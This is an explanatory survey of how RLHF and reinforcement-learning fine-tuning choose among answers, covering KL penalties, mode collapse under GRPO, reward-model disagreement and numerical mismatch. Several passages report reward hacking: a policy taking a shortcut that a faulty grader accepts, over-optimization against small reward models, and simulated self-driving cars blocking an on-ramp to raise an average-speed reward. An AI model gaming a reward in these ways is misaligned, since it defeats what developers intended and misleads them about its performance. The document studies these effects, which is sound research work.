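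By the same equation, an answer that the reference model gives one tenth as often as another needs 2.3β more reward to become equally likely in the fine-tuned model. In one of their simulations, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while a rarer answer had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The equation predicts that the two are equally likely at β = 0.132, and the preferred answer did switch from the common one to the rarer one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. So a developer can reverse a model's preference by changing β without changing the reward.

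If two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the reference model, whatever β is. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the penalty therefore never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and any other output earned 0. Across a range of β values and seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most settled on 1, which the original model favored.

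The formula only partly explains this result. It predicts that 1 will stay more common than 2, in the same ratio as in the original model, so the best policy would still produce 2 sometimes unless the original model almost never did. It also doesn't explain why different runs settled on different numbers. The likely cause is how training proceeds from one update to the next, which the formula for the optimum leaves out.

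A second experiment gave weaker signs of collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts with a learned reward model. Before training, the model gave an average of 4.01 functionally distinct answers per prompt. After training with two standard algorithms, the averages were 3.96 and 3.88, changes smaller than the measurement error of about 0.25. Measured diversity in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, but measured diversity in wording rose.

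### Choosing among correct answers

Verifiable rewards create exact ties between policies. If valid answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, infinitely many policies achieve the maximum expected reward of 1. A policy that always repeats one valid answer scores as well as one that varies among thousands. Dymetman examines how the penalty resolves these ties. For any positive β, the penalty leaves a single optimum. As β approaches zero, this optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on validity, which is the distribution produced by sampling from the reference model and discarding every invalid answer. Of all policies that give only valid answers, this limit has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model.

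The best policy approaches this limit quickly as β shrinks. If the reference model gives valid outputs 10% of the time, the best policy at β = 0.1 is within a total variation distance of 0.0004 of the limit. Xu therefore describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker that leads to the optimal policy closest to the base model.

The tie-breaker decides between valid answers only if their rewards are exactly equal. Suppose one valid answer scores 1.001 while the others score 1. As β approaches zero, the best policy concentrates on that answer. If it made up 1% of the reference model's valid answers, it becomes as likely as all the other valid answers combined at a β of about 0.0002. Developers who add a small bonus for style or brevity to a verifiable reward therefore have to compare the bonus with β as well as with the reward for correctness.

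Errors in a verifiable reward are usually large. When a faulty grader accepts a wrong answer, that answer's reward is 1 instead of 0, and at β = 0.1 the limit on the total variation distance is 0.9999. The actual effect depends on how often the reference model gives that answer compared with correct ones. Suppose the grader starts to accept a shortcut that the reference model takes in 1% of its attempts. If the reference model solves the problem properly in 50% of attempts, the policy for very small β takes the shortcut about 2% of the time. If it solves the problem in only 1% of attempts, the policy takes the shortcut half the time. The same grading error therefore does much more harm on hard problems.

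A fixed β has different effects on easy and hard problems. Dymetman calculates the β at which the best policy produces valid output 90% of the time. It is 0.23 if the reference model's output is valid 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is valid half the time. If the reference model already reaches 90%, β can be arbitrarily large. Matrenok and colleagues study an objective that makes β vary with difficulty by rewarding the model if at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a verifiable reward, they prove that the best policy under this objective is the same as under the ordinary objective with β divided by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the trained model's success rate. With four attempts, the penalty is 250 times as strong on a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, and about a third as strong on one that it solves 10% of the time.

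### What the network cannot represent

The proof of uniqueness covers every possible probability distribution, but training can reach only those that the network can represent. Dymetman predicts, qualitatively and without a proof, that this restriction can make a small β lead to collapse. A network can easily learn to repeat one valid answer, but matching the reference model's proportions over all valid answers is much harder because the network needs the right probability at every point where those answers diverge. As β shrinks, even a slight advantage in the share of valid answers outweighs any difference in KL divergence, so training favors the policy that repeats one answer.

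In a toy experiment, each answer is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is valid if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last. After training, the policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 combined at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1. The reference model conditioned on validity gives about 49% to the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222.

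The restriction only partly explains the second result. A policy that always starts and ends with 0 but varies the middle token doesn't need to remember the first token. Its output is always valid, and it can stay closer to the reference model than a policy that always gives 000, so it scores higher on the objective. Training apparently got stuck before reaching it. Dymetman also reports that a policy without the restriction collapsed at small β, and that starting from a solution for a moderate β reduced the problem substantially.

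A variant of the example also shows that the jump may return if the network is restricted. Suppose the reference model gives all 27 sequences equal probability and β is very small. A policy that always starts and ends with 0 and leaves the middle token free is then as good as one that does the same with 1. The network can't mix the two policies freely, because it can't remember the first token when choosing the last. A tiny bonus for sequences that start with 1 therefore moves the best policy almost entirely from the first to the second.

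Language models can look back over the whole text, so they are far less restricted than this toy policy. But Dymetman cites earlier proofs that, for some simple validity checks, no standard language model can exactly match the reference model conditioned on passing the check. How often this matters in real training is unknown.

### Familiar answers and majority tastes

The preference data may favor one of two equally good answers before any retraining noise comes in. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of the loss of variety after RLHF to typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as true quality plus w times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the reference model. Putting this into the tilting formula gives

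π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + w/β) × exp(true quality/β)

If two jokes are equally good, only the first factor affects their relative probabilities. Suppose the reference model produces one 60% of the time and the other 40%, and w = 0.1. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 2, and the more common joke's share rises to 69%. At β = 0.01 the exponent is 11, and its share rises to 99%.

To check whether the bias exists, they took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. People rated the more typical answer as more helpful on average, and the estimated w was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, so we can't put them directly into the formula for whole answers. Equal correctness also doesn't guarantee equal quality,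 since a typical answer may be clearer.

Typicality bias makes a model's answers less varied, but it doesn't necessarily make retraining less predictable. Two reward models trained on the same kind of data will probably both favor familiar text and so push their policies in the same direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always cause a loss of variety, and that a fine-tuned model's answers can be more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data.

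Training with the penalty can also turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity, which is called preference collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* cites 2024 work by Xiao and colleagues showing that RLHF with a KL penalty tends to amplify majority-style answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the answers' scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the reference model gives both equally often, the best policy therefore gives A 60% of the time at β = 1, but 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

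At β = 0.01, a 51% to 49% split in favor of A is enough to make the best policy give A 98% of the time. If a second round of labeling produced a 49% to 51% split, the new best policy would give B 98% of the time. The penalty makes this change continuous, but a user of the two models would see the usual answer switch from A to B.

### Privacy and statistical guarantees

Results on differential privacy make a stronger case for the penalty. A procedure is differentially private if changing one record in its data changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a small factor. The exponential mechanism, a standard way to achieve this, picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. In *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe that the tilting formula is the same mechanism with each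 option's weight multiplied by its probability under the reference model. An answer sampled from the best policy is therefore private to some degree without any added noise.

The privacy guarantee and the stability bound come from the same calculation. If changing one label moves no score by more than 0.0001, then at β = 0.01 the probability of any set of answers changes by a factor of at most e^0.02, or about 2%. For a thousand changed labels, the factor could be as large as e^20, so the guarantee is much less useful when developers collect a new dataset. In RLHF, the result also requires a linear reward model and data that cover the relevant answers well. The guarantee limits what someone could learn about the labelers' choices from a sampled answer, but not from the trained weights.

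The penalty also limits the harm from scoring errors. A policy's shortfall from the optimum is β times its KL divergence from the best policy, by the identity behind the uniqueness proof. If the scores are wrong by at most ε, this shortfall is at most ε²/(2β). Without the penalty, the limit on lost reward is 2ε. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the limit is 0.0005 with the penalty and 0.02 without it. Halving the error divides the penalized limit by four but the unpenalized limit only by two, which helps explain why statisticians can prove stronger results about how much data the penalized problem needs. If β is only 0.001, however, the penalized limit rises to 0.05, which is larger than the unpenalized one.

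These guarantees all depend on the largest error in any score, and a reward model may be badly wrong about a few strange answers. Suppose the reference model gives a nonsensical answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it 2 points above everything else. At β = 0.1, the error multiplies the answer's odds by e^20, about 485 million, so the best policy gives it 99.8% of the time. Always giving that answer would add 2 points of reward and incur a penalty of only about 1.4.

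Such cases are a general problem when errors are heavy-tailed. Each time an answer's probability under the reference model drops tenfold, the penalty can cancel only another 2.3β of undeserved reward. If large errors become rare more slowly than that, the most overrated answers dominate Z. If the errors have no upper limit, Z can be infinite, in which case no best policy exists. Dymetman's proof rules this out by assuming that the reward has an upper bound. Developers can enforce this bound by capping the scores, but in the example the cap would have to keep the nonsensical answer's undeserved lead below about 1.4 to stop it from dominating.

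### Penalties in practice

According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β during training, raising it when the policy had moved too far from the reference model and lowering it when it had moved too little. Runs with different seeds therefore ended at about the same distance from the reference model, which made them easier to compare, but two policies at the same distance can still behave quite differently.

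Recent practice varies, especially in training for reasoning. GX-Chen and colleagues used penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 in their experiments with the 1-or-2 task. Dymetman names two 2025 papers, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and *DAPO*, that advocate dropping the penalty on the grounds that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning, which may have to move far from what the reference model would write. Matrenok and colleagues, however, call the penalty "a prerequisite for non-degenerate optimal policies". Without it, every policy that always succeeds again scores equally well, and the objective doesn't favor the one closest to the reference model.

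Other developers keep the penalty but change its form. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) corrects how the algorithm computes the penalty and periodically updates the reference model. The method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO on competition mathematics problems, but it combines several changes, so the gain doesn't show how much the penalty contributes. Updating the reference model also weakens the penalty over time. If training reached the exact optimum before each update, two rounds at the same β would multiply the original probabilities by exp(2r/β), the same as one round at half the β. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 would equal one at 0.01.

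Training without a KL penalty usually still limits the size of each update. GRPO and the older algorithm PPO do this by clipping, which removes the incentive to push the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities beyond a set range. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that this ratio can be a poor measure of how much the policy has changed when the vocabulary contains many rare tokens. A token that goes from 0.001% to 0.01% has a ratio of ten but hardly affects the output, while going from 50% to 60% affects it much more with a ratio of only 1.2. Clipping also limits change only relative to a recent version of the policy, so many small updates can still move it far from the reference model.

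## How does training itself choose among equally rewarded behaviors?

The formula for the best policy describes where training would end if it ran to completion with exact gradients. Developers stop much earlier, and each update depends on a small sample of answers. This is why GX-Chen and colleagues' runs could settle on different numbers even though 1 and 2 earned the same reward. The answer a model settles on depends partly on how common each answer was at the start, and partly on which answers happened to be sampled before all the samples earned the same reward.

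### One update, step by step

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The policy gives A and B a probability of 40% each and C 20%. It has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit.

1. GRPO samples four answers and happens to get A twice, B once and C once. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.
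2. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct sample gets an adjusted reward of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73.
3. Each sample moves its own answer's logit by a quarter of its adjusted reward, if the step size is 1. A's logit rises by 0.29 and B's by 0.14, while C's falls by 0.43.
4. The new probabilities are 47% for A, 41% for B and 12% for C.

A gained more than B only because it came up twice. If the four samples had been A three times and C once, B would have fallen from 40% to 35%, even though it is correct, because A's gain would have exceeded C's loss. In either case, A is now more likely than B to come up more often in the next group.

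A group of samples doesn't change the policy when every sample earns the same reward. If all four answers are correct, for example, each reward equals the mean, so every adjusted reward is zero, as a short derivation in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows. When 88% of the model's answers are correct, about 60% of groups of four are all correct, and at 99% this rises to 96%. So once the model nearly always succeeds, training has little further effect on the ratio of A to B, whatever that ratio is.

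### Does a small lead grow?

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, calculate the expected effect of one update on two correct answers when there is no KL penalty:

expected change in log(p_A/p_B) = η × A⁺ × K × (p_A − p_B)

Here η is the step size, A⁺ is the adjusted reward of a correct answer and K is the number of samples. If the two answers are equally likely, the expected change is zero, but an uneven sample soon makes one more likely than the other. In a toy problem with three correct answers, Lochab and colleagues started GRPO with equal probabilities, and it collapsed onto an arbitrary one. An answer whose probability is far below 1/K is rarely sampled again. At a probability of 1% and K = 8, it appears in only 8% of groups, and in the others its probability tends to fall relative to those of the correct answers that do appear.

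Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, remove the sampling noise altogether. They assume a separate logit for each outcome, exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and prove that

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a_i is the advantage of outcome i, its reward minus the policy's current average. The abstract describes the growth as linear in the reward difference, which would mean no growth for ties. But the theorem multiplies each advantage by a probability, so when two outcomes earn the same above-average reward, the more common one pulls ahead.

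Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers grows exponentially and that collapse onto one of them is inevitable. This overstates the speed when the rewards are exactly tied, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks as wrong answers disappear. Suppose correct answers A and B start at 42% and 38%, and the wrong answer at 20%. Solving the equation gives 57% for A and 42% for B when the wrong answer has fallen to 1%. When it has fallen to 0.01%, A has 77% and B has 23%, but the drop from 1% to 0.01% takes almost a hundred times as long as the drop from 20% to 1%. A run that stops at a sensible point would keep both answers, unless sampling noise had already removed one.

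By the same equation, early stopping can favor the worse of two nearly tied answers. Suppose answer A has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 60%, B has a reward of 1.0 and a probability of 10%, and C has a reward of 0 and the remaining 30%. The average reward is 0.64. A's advantage times its probability is 0.156 and B's is 0.036, so A's lead over B grows even though B has the higher reward. B starts to catch up only after C has become rare, and training may end before then.

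Whether a lead grows systematically depends on how the update translates advantages into probabilities. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) uses replicator dynamics, equations from evolutionary theory in which each answer's growth rate equals its advantage. Under GRPO, two correct answers then grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays constant apart from sampling noise. The noise acts like genetic drift, in which one variant of a gene can take over a population by luck. In the standard model of drift, a variant's chance of taking over equals its starting share, so an answer that starts with a 1% share would take over in about one run in a hundred. GRPO's drift may stop before any answer takes over, because groups in which every answer is correct cause no update.

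Sinha and colleagues tested their account on a grid where two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths almost every time, even with a bonus for randomness. By analogy, a kind of answer that a model can phrase in many ways may start with an advantage over one it can phrase in few.

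They also trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, on puzzles with many valid solutions. After GRPO, samples from the model covered 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid solutions in three domains, averaged over five seeds. A variant that divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group reached 44%, 90% and 61%. The improvement fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because dividing by frequency gives rare answers a larger reward and would increase variety regardless of what had reduced it.

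### From single answers to strategies

In a real language model, all answers share the same weights instead of each having its own logit, so raising the probability of one proof by induction also tends to raise the probability of others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) build their theory on this coupling in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. For each answer, they take the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the weights. The dot product of two answers' gradients measures how much an update on one changes the other's log-probability. They define a strategy as a group of answers that reinforce each other and respond similarly to updates on the other answers. In correct solutions by Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, these groups largely matched the solution methods that another language model identified.

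Their first theorem covers GRPO and two variants, DAPO and GSPO. Under its assumptions, after a burn-in of far fewer steps than an answer has tokens, a single strategy very probably holds almost all the probability for a given question. The assumptions are that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1, that each update uses fresh samples, and that 1/η is much larger than the answer length L but much smaller than L³. For η = 0.000001, answers of a thousand tokens satisfy the condition on 1/η.

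The second theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies across a test set, proportional to

m × N^(accuracy − γ)

where m is the smallest number of strategies that any question had at the start, N is the number of questions, and γ limits how often an answer to one question is also the right answer to another. With 500 questions, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% raises the minimum about 3.5 times. Huang and colleagues argue that training shrinks the number of strategies until it falls below this minimum, at which point accuracy must collapse.

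The step from fewer strategies to lower accuracy is the weaker part of the argument. A model that always used one sound method for each question could still answer every question correctly, and a minimum known only up to a constant factor doesn't clearly rule this out.

In the experiments, accuracy on AIME26, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose and then dropped abruptly under all five standard training recipes. Two of these included a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The proof that such a penalty can fail requires a reward gap that is large relative to β, so it doesn't cover exact ties. The expected collapse did not occur on GPQA. The paper attributes this to GPQA's multiple-choice format, in which many questions share the same correct letter and γ is close to 1.

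Huang and colleagues tested this more directly by adding prompts that suggested four different methods per question and a penalty for letting any method grow faster than the others. Qwen3-4B then scored 56.7% on AIME26, compared with 43.3% for the best standard recipe, a difference of about four problems out of 30. Adding the prompts to GRPO without the penalty left the score at 43.3%. Keeping several methods in use therefore seems to have helped, whether or not the theory correctly explains the late drop.

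### Traits that the reward ignores

An update changes the probability of every token in a sampled answer, including tokens that had nothing to do with the reward. In Feng and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, only failed answers can contain a truthful admission of failure. When a group contains both successes and failures, the failures get negative adjusted rewards, so training pushes down the probability of the admissions along with that of the wrong arithmetic. The push was downward in all 517 groups they examined. Shielding the admissions from this push raised the rate of admission by 0.19 on average in three pairs of runs. Later experiments with up to 20 pairs did not show that shielding reliably made runs more alike.

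Sampling can still change such a trait late in training. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the random numbers used to sample later answers. By step 300, the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 0.11 to 0.88, while its success at the puzzles varied much less. This was the widest range in eight such tests, and the median standard deviation across them was 0.10, so most continuations stayed much closer together.

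### When the scores barely differ

Training can be very slow even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the current policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so an accurate reward model can still give all the likely answers nearly the same score. Changing the probabilities of those answers then hardly changes the expected reward, and the objective is almost flat.

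They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

with other factors, such as the answer length and the penalty weight, held fixed. Shrinking all score differences a thousandfold cuts the variance by a factor of a million and makes this minimum time a hundred times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It bounds the true reward as well as the learned one, because a policy that barely moves can't improve by any measure.

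To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, to follow instructions. They used ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, as the "true" reward and trained five other reward models on its preferences. The five differed in how many of their training comparisons used the policy's own answers rather than answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth reward model ranked answers as ArmoRM did but with smaller gaps between scores. The table gives the properties of three of the five trained models, the sixth model and ArmoRM, after scaling to a common range.

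| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy on each reward three times, for six epochs (passes through the prompts) each time. The compressed reward, though perfectly accurate, raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, one learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward directly. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged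 over both kinds of answers. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the compressed one helps make the accuracy correlation negative. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

Razin and colleagues measured only the speed of learning, so we are inferring, though plausibly, that a flat objective also makes the outcome more sensitive to noise. Suppose one answer's true reward is 0.01 higher than another's, and the reward model's independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The reward model then ranks the worse answer higher 44% of the time. If a group contains just these two answers, GRPO's rescaling makes the push toward the wrong one as strong as it would be for a large, genuine difference. Without this rescaling, a flat objective could instead make repeated runs end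 up more alike, because a policy that learns slowly also stays close to the reference model.

### How rounding errors change a run

A language model chooses each token by comparing a random number with the tokens' cumulative probabilities. If the random number is 0.5 and the boundary between two tokens is at 0.499999 in one run and 0.500001 in another, the runs choose different tokens. The rest of the answer, its reward and the next update may then differ too. An error of a millionth rarely changes any given token, but it would change about 16,600 tokens in a run of 16.6 billion.

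To see how rounding errors spread, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, changed one number in the first layer's input for a single token by the smallest amount the number format allows. The resulting change in later tokens' log-probabilities was 69–91% as large as the usual difference between the log-probabilities computed by the software that samples answers and those computed by the software that updates the weights.

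A fixed seed doesn't guarantee a repeatable run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports post-training runs that used the same base model, seed and way of splitting the model across processors but were not bit-for-bit identical. Outside language modeling, *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) reports that when investment policies were trained by reinforcement learning, repeated runs with one seed covered 70% of the range of test returns found across 100 seeds.

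Developers can remove the variation caused by how many requests the hardware handles at once. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that routines Thinking Machines Lab released for this purpose in September 2025 gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. *Detent* (2026) has since reduced the slowdown to 4–17% more time per token and can replay sampled training answers exactly, for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

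Rounding differences between the sampling and training software also bias the updates. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics, the two programs assigned different probabilities to 88% of tokens. For equally uncertain tokens, the typical mismatch was 65–96% as large as the change from one training step. The sampler tends to pick tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the trainer does, so part of the error has the same sign on every token and accumulates over long answers.

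With the ordinary software, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300. With software modified to remove the mismatch by making the two sets of probabilities identical, accuracy reached 36.7%. Each setup was run only once, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also found that the mismatch alone can destabilize training, and that well-chosen corrections work nearly as well as removing it.

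This complicates Huang and colleagues' explanation of late collapse, which leaves out numerical mismatch. Some of the sudden drops they saw might come from the software rather than from a loss of strategies, but 300 stable steps don't rule out a strategy collapse later. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead treats the mismatch as an optimization problem that grows with gradient noise, and reports that lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly lengthen keeps training stable. The numerical and optimization explanations could both be partly right, since *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates a numerical part of the mismatch that stays roughly constant from a part that changes as training updates the model.

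Even when the two programs compute identical probabilities, training can still depend on the hardware setup. In Zhu and colleagues' system, some gradients depend on how the trainer splits long texts across processors. Developers can also fix the order of every calculation, which makes a run with a given seed repeatable, but *Beyond Model Capacity* points out that this doesn't reduce the differences between seeds.

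## How much do reward models trained on the same data disagree?

Even if developers make a training run exactly repeatable, its outcome depends on which reward model they use. If they train a second reward model on the same comparisons with a new random seed, it usually predicts people's choices about as well as the first but scores many individual answers differently. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. The data largely determine how well a model does on examples like those it learned from, but its scores on other examples depend partly on chance.

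Suppose that in every comparison people preferred the more accurate answer, which was also the longer one. A reward model that scores accuracy and one that scores length would both predict every choice. Further comparisons from the same source wouldn't distinguish them, because the more accurate answer would be longer there too. They would disagree about long, inaccurate answers, which are absent from the data. A policy trained on the length-based scores would soon produce such answers, because reinforcement learning makes the highest-scoring answers more likely.

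Real preference data are noisy, which leaves more room for disagreement. Two reward models that each predict 70% of choices correctly can disagree on anywhere from none to 60% of pairs, depending on how much their errors overlap.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this disagreement in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained T5, a small language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models with five more seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between an assistant's replies.

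To see whether the reward models would choose the same answers, the study used best-of-n sampling, in which a policy writes n answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table gives the reward models' accuracy, with its standard deviation, and how often two of them picked the same one of 16 answers.

| Task and model size | Accuracy | Same pick, same pretraining seed | Same pick, different pretraining seeds |
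|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

Accuracy hardly varied between seeds, but two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time. Random picks would have matched 6% of the time. Larger reward models were more accurate but did not agree more, and among those that shared a pretraining seed, agreement fell with size. On a third task, judging whether a source text supports a summary, accuracy was between 87% and 91%, with a standard deviation again of about one percentage point.

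Agreement also falls as the number of candidates rises. For the largest summary models with different pretraining seeds, it was 78% with two candidates, 40% with 16 and 26% with 64.

Reward models that pick different answers can still score each other's picks well above average. For the same models, the average summary scored 0.67, and a reward model's own pick out of 64 scored 2.88. Reward models with other pretraining seeds gave that pick 2.35 on average, so their scores showed 76% of the improvement over the average summary that the first model's scores showed. The share was also 76% with only two candidates.

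A simple calculation accounts for both numbers. If two models' scores for the answers to a prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, they prefer the same answer of two with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An agreement of 78% implies a correlation of 0.77. If the two models' scores also have the same spread, the second model should find 77% of the improvement that the first one finds, whatever the number of candidates. The measured share was almost exactly that. Agreement can therefore drop from 78% to 26% without the reward models getting worse at judging the best answers. With more candidates, more answers are nearly tied at the top, and small differences in score decide among them. For the two smaller sizes, the share of the improvement fell by two to three percentage points as candidates were added.

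On this evidence, changing the seed reduces reward only modestly in best-of-n sampling but changes the chosen answer for most prompts. Whether users would notice depends on how the top candidates differ, which these agreement rates don't measure. The two chosen answers may be paraphrases, or one may mention a caveat that the other leaves out.

### Agreement falls as training proceeds

Best-of-n sampling changes a policy only mildly. With 64 candidates, the KL divergence from the original policy is at most 3.2, and reinforcement learning usually produces a much larger divergence. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore tracked how well reward models agreed as summarization policies were trained. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries for each test prompt and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages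 0 for unrelated ones.

The average correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for reward models with different pretraining seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a policy becomes closely tuned to the particular reward model used to train it. The correlation may also have fallen partly because training made each policy's summaries more alike. The five summaries would then be harder to rank, so the correlation could fall even if the reward models still agreed about larger differences.

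Eisenstein and colleagues scored the finished policies with a larger reward model trained on the same data. When the training reward came from a 3-billion-parameter model, cutting the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.01, which allows stronger optimization, raised the policy's average score from 0.79 to 1.73. With a 220-million-parameter model, the same cut caused over-optimization and lowered the score from −0.40 to −1.78. The smaller models' accuracy on held-out comparisons was 65.8%, only 5.6 points below that of the 3-billion-parameter models, so that test would not have predicted how severe the over-optimization became.

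### When a learned reward works only once

Developers often judge a learned reward by the policy they trained with it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) asked whether the same reward could train another policy from scratch. They worked with simulated robots and grid worlds, where they knew the true reward and could generate the comparisons from it.

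In each round of training by McKinney and colleagues, a policy called the sampler produced behavior, a simulated judge compared pieces of it, and the reward network learned from the comparisons. The sampler then trained on the updated reward. After the last round, they froze the reward network and used it to train a new policy, the relearner.

The first environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Each reward network learned from 2,000 comparisons. McKinney and colleagues varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they trained ten reward networks, then five relearners on each network. Training the samplers for longer made them perform better but made the relearners perform worse.

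They suggest that the comparisons are responsible. In an example with 8 million steps, most of the compared movements were good, so the reward network was trained on little of the clumsy movement that a new policy starts with. In an example with 1 million steps, the comparisons covered good and bad movement more evenly. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the mix of comparisons while holding the sampler's training fixed.

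The second environment was a 20-by-20 grid divided into an inner and an outer room, with a reward for staying in the inner one. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the comparisons included little data from the outer room, and some reward networks wrongly gave parts of it high scores. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, though averaging has had more mixed results in language models.

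In the grid experiment, McKinney and colleagues calculated the best policy for each frozen reward, with a small bonus for randomness, instead of training one. The differences between relearners therefore came from the rewards, not from chance in policy training. The samplers' performance did not reveal these differences, since it was about the same whether the reward came from one network or five.

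In a simpler 10-by-10 grid, longer sampler training moved the learned reward further from the true one but didn't noticeably hurt the relearners. The distance measure ignores differences in scale and other changes that can't affect the best policy. The result fits Xu's analysis, in which a reward error matters only if it changes which action is best.

Unlike these agents, a language model normally starts out able to write sensible text, so its first outputs are less likely to be unlike anything the comparisons covered. The concern is greater when developers reuse a reward model with a different starting model. Razin and colleagues trained several language models against the same set of reward models and found that which reward model produced the largest true improvement depended on the starting model.

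### Repairing a reward instead of learning it

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used McKinney and colleagues' test in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method starts from a human-written reward, which may be badly flawed, and learns a correction from comparisons. For instance, one of their rewards for controlling self-driving cars measured average speed, and the trained cars blocked an on-ramp, which kept highway traffic moving fast. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behavior that the comparisons show is overrated, and leaves the rest of the written reward unchanged.

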